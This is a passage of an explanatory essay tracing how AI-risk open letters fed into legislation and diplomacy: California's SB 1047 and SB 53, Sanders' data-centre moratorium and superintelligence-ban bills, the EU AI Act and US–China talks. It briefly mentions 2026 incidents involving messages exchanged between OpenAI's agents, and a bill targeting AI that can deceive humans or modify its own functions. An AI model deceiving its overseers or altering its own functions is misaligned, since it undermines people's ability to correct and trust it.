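In California, the link between the letters and legislation is an organiser more than the text of a letter. The extinction statement made the Center for AI Safety much better known, which very likely helped the center when it lobbied state legislators. In 2024 its political arm co-sponsored a state bill, SB 1047, that would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophic harm and be able to shut their models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Scott Wiener, the legislator who wrote SB 1047, then wrote a milder bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025.

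### A bill that quotes the letters

The letters' wording appears most clearly in a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders proposed in March 2026 to stop the construction of data centres until Congress had passed laws to protect the public from AI. In its opening findings, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) reproduces several sentences of the pause letter, including the request for a six-month stop, and quotes the 2025 demand for a prohibition almost word for word.

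These are two of sixteen items. Most of the others are remarks by executives about lost jobs, surveillance or wanting to slow down if everyone else did. Sanders also wanted to keep electricity bills down and protect the climate and union jobs. He would probably have written the bill without the letters, but they let him say that the experts were on his side.

None of the signers had asked for the bill, which would stop anyone from building or upgrading a data centre that trains or runs AI at scale. The institute's staff had deliberately limited the pause to the largest training runs. A politician can use a letter's authority to support a policy that many of its signers would oppose, and the signers have no way to withdraw that authority.

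### The bill to ban superintelligence

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act appears to turn the statement into legislation. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced it on 3 September 2026, less than a year after the institute called for a prohibition. It would make developing or deploying superintelligence a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison. It would also pause work on other advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules.

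The sponsors didn't give the statement as their reason, although its 134,000 signatures asked for the same ban they were proposing. They cited the summer's incidents and the labs' own promises instead, including one that a lab had since withdrawn. The announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, begins with the incidents and quotes messages that OpenAI's agents had sent one another. It then lists the promises. OpenAI had written that it would "halt further development" if its safeguards fell behind, Meta had said something similar, and Anthropic had promised in 2023 to pause. The announcement says the bill "holds these frontier labs to their words". Common Dreams also describes the bill as a response to the security lapses.

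The text differs from the statement too:

| | Superintelligence statement (2025) | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks | AI that matches or exceeds humans across a broad range of tasks, or could overthrow a government |
| When the ban ends | After scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | Never |
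| Who enforces it | Nobody named | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence |

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, shares the institute's goal and the word "superintelligence" but little else. It sets a much lower threshold for superintelligence than the institute does, so low that a prosecutor might apply it to models already on sale. According to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the bill would also ban systems with "precursor" traits, such as the ability to deceive humans or to modify their own functions.

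Senator Josh Hawley had already introduced a bill covering artificial superintelligence more than three weeks before the statement, on 29 September 2025 according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). The bill's text, as reproduced by Congress.wiki, calls for plans to prevent or manage superintelligence, including "potential nationalization". Hawley had asked Altman about the pause letter in 2023, so if a letter did influence him, it was that one.

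A few lab employees have endorsed the ban. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) names Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind. Supporting a bill that could send one's managers to prison is much bolder than signing a statement. But the bill has not become law, and according to the same report, it is unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress.

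Other activity in Washington fits the same pattern. A congressman endorsed "Pacing the Frontier," but the sponsors of another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, cited an incident.

### Talks with China

Several of the statements depend on an agreement between governments, in practice the United States and China. Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026 was the obvious occasion for one. Roll Call reports that Sanders urged Trump to seek a joint ban on superintelligence, while Representative Ro Khanna wanted basic inspections and safety standards.

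Trump had told the UN General Assembly that week that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. He also said that he would call AI "superintelligence" from then on, because "artificial" makes it sound fake, and that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Tegmark had wanted to stigmatise the race to superintelligence, but eleven months later the president was talking about winning it.

After the visit, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders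 agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that this second agreement appeared in no written statement. The incident channel could lead to more, but so far the talks haven't produced a rule that a lab must follow.

### Which of these binds a lab?

| Measure | Link to a letter | Does it bind a lab in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's executive order, 2023 | Resembles one request in the pause letter | No, Trump revoked it |
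| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Sunak quoted the extinction statement | No, it has no legal force |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Parliamentarians answered the pause letter | Yes |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | An organiser had backed its predecessor | Yes |
| Data centre moratorium bill, 2026 | Quotes two of the letters | No, it is only a bill |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, 2026 | Shares the aim of the 2025 statement | No, it is only a bill |
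| U.S.–China dialogue, 2026 | Some signers wanted such talks | No |

The EU's law is the stronger of the two in force. Since August 2025 it has required companies to assess and reduce the most serious risks of their largest models and to report serious incidents. It presumes that a model is in this group if training took more than 10 trillion trillion calculations, about half the estimate for GPT-4. The law lets the Commission fine companies from August 2026, and order them to restrict a dangerous model or withdraw it from the European market. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the law's rules on risky uses such as hiring, but not its rules for the largest models.

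SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical incidents to the state. A lab can rewrite its framework if it publishes and explains the change. The law would therefore allow Anthropic's February 2026 decision to drop its promise to pause.

Both laws have probably made labs document their risks more carefully, and the EU's could one day keep a model off the market. The signers of the first letter wanted training runs delayed, but neither law required that.

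### Could the letters have done harm?

Labs may learn from an ignored letter that ignoring letters is safe. They faced no visible consequences for continuing to train models through the summer of 2023. But by 2026, OpenAI was helping to word a statement by its own staff and endorsing it within hours, which it probably wouldn't have done if it thought letters could safely be ignored. It may instead have learned the perhaps worse lesson that it could turn a letter to its advantage by helping to write it.

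Repeated alarms may also lose their force, as happens with other dangers. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States where more of the earlier warnings had been false. Unlike tornado warnings, letters about extinction give no date, so a quiet year doesn't prove them wrong. The two years of improving attitudes that Gallup recorded could be a sign of fatigue, but if so, the fatigue has passed. In Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll, more than three years after the first letter, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

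The third worry is that labs agree in public that AI is dangerous and then lobby to weaken the rules that follow. Aguirre accuses them of "aggressively lobbying against regulation", but offers no figures. Better evidence comes from California, where OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, although the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed the extinction statement the year before. Lawmakers replaced the bill's duty to prevent catastrophes with a duty to publish plans. Newsom had his own reasons for vetoing the bill, including that it applied only to the largest models, whether or not their use was risky, so the labs were not solely responsible.

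It's hard to blame the letters for this lobbying, since the companies would have lobbied anyway. The extinction statement may have made the lobbying slightly easier, because an executive who had signed it could oppose a particular bill without seeming careless about the risk. By September 2026, however, the labs were no longer the main obstacle to a federal law. Fortune reported that Amodei, Altman and Musk were all calling for more oversight, while the president was resisting it.
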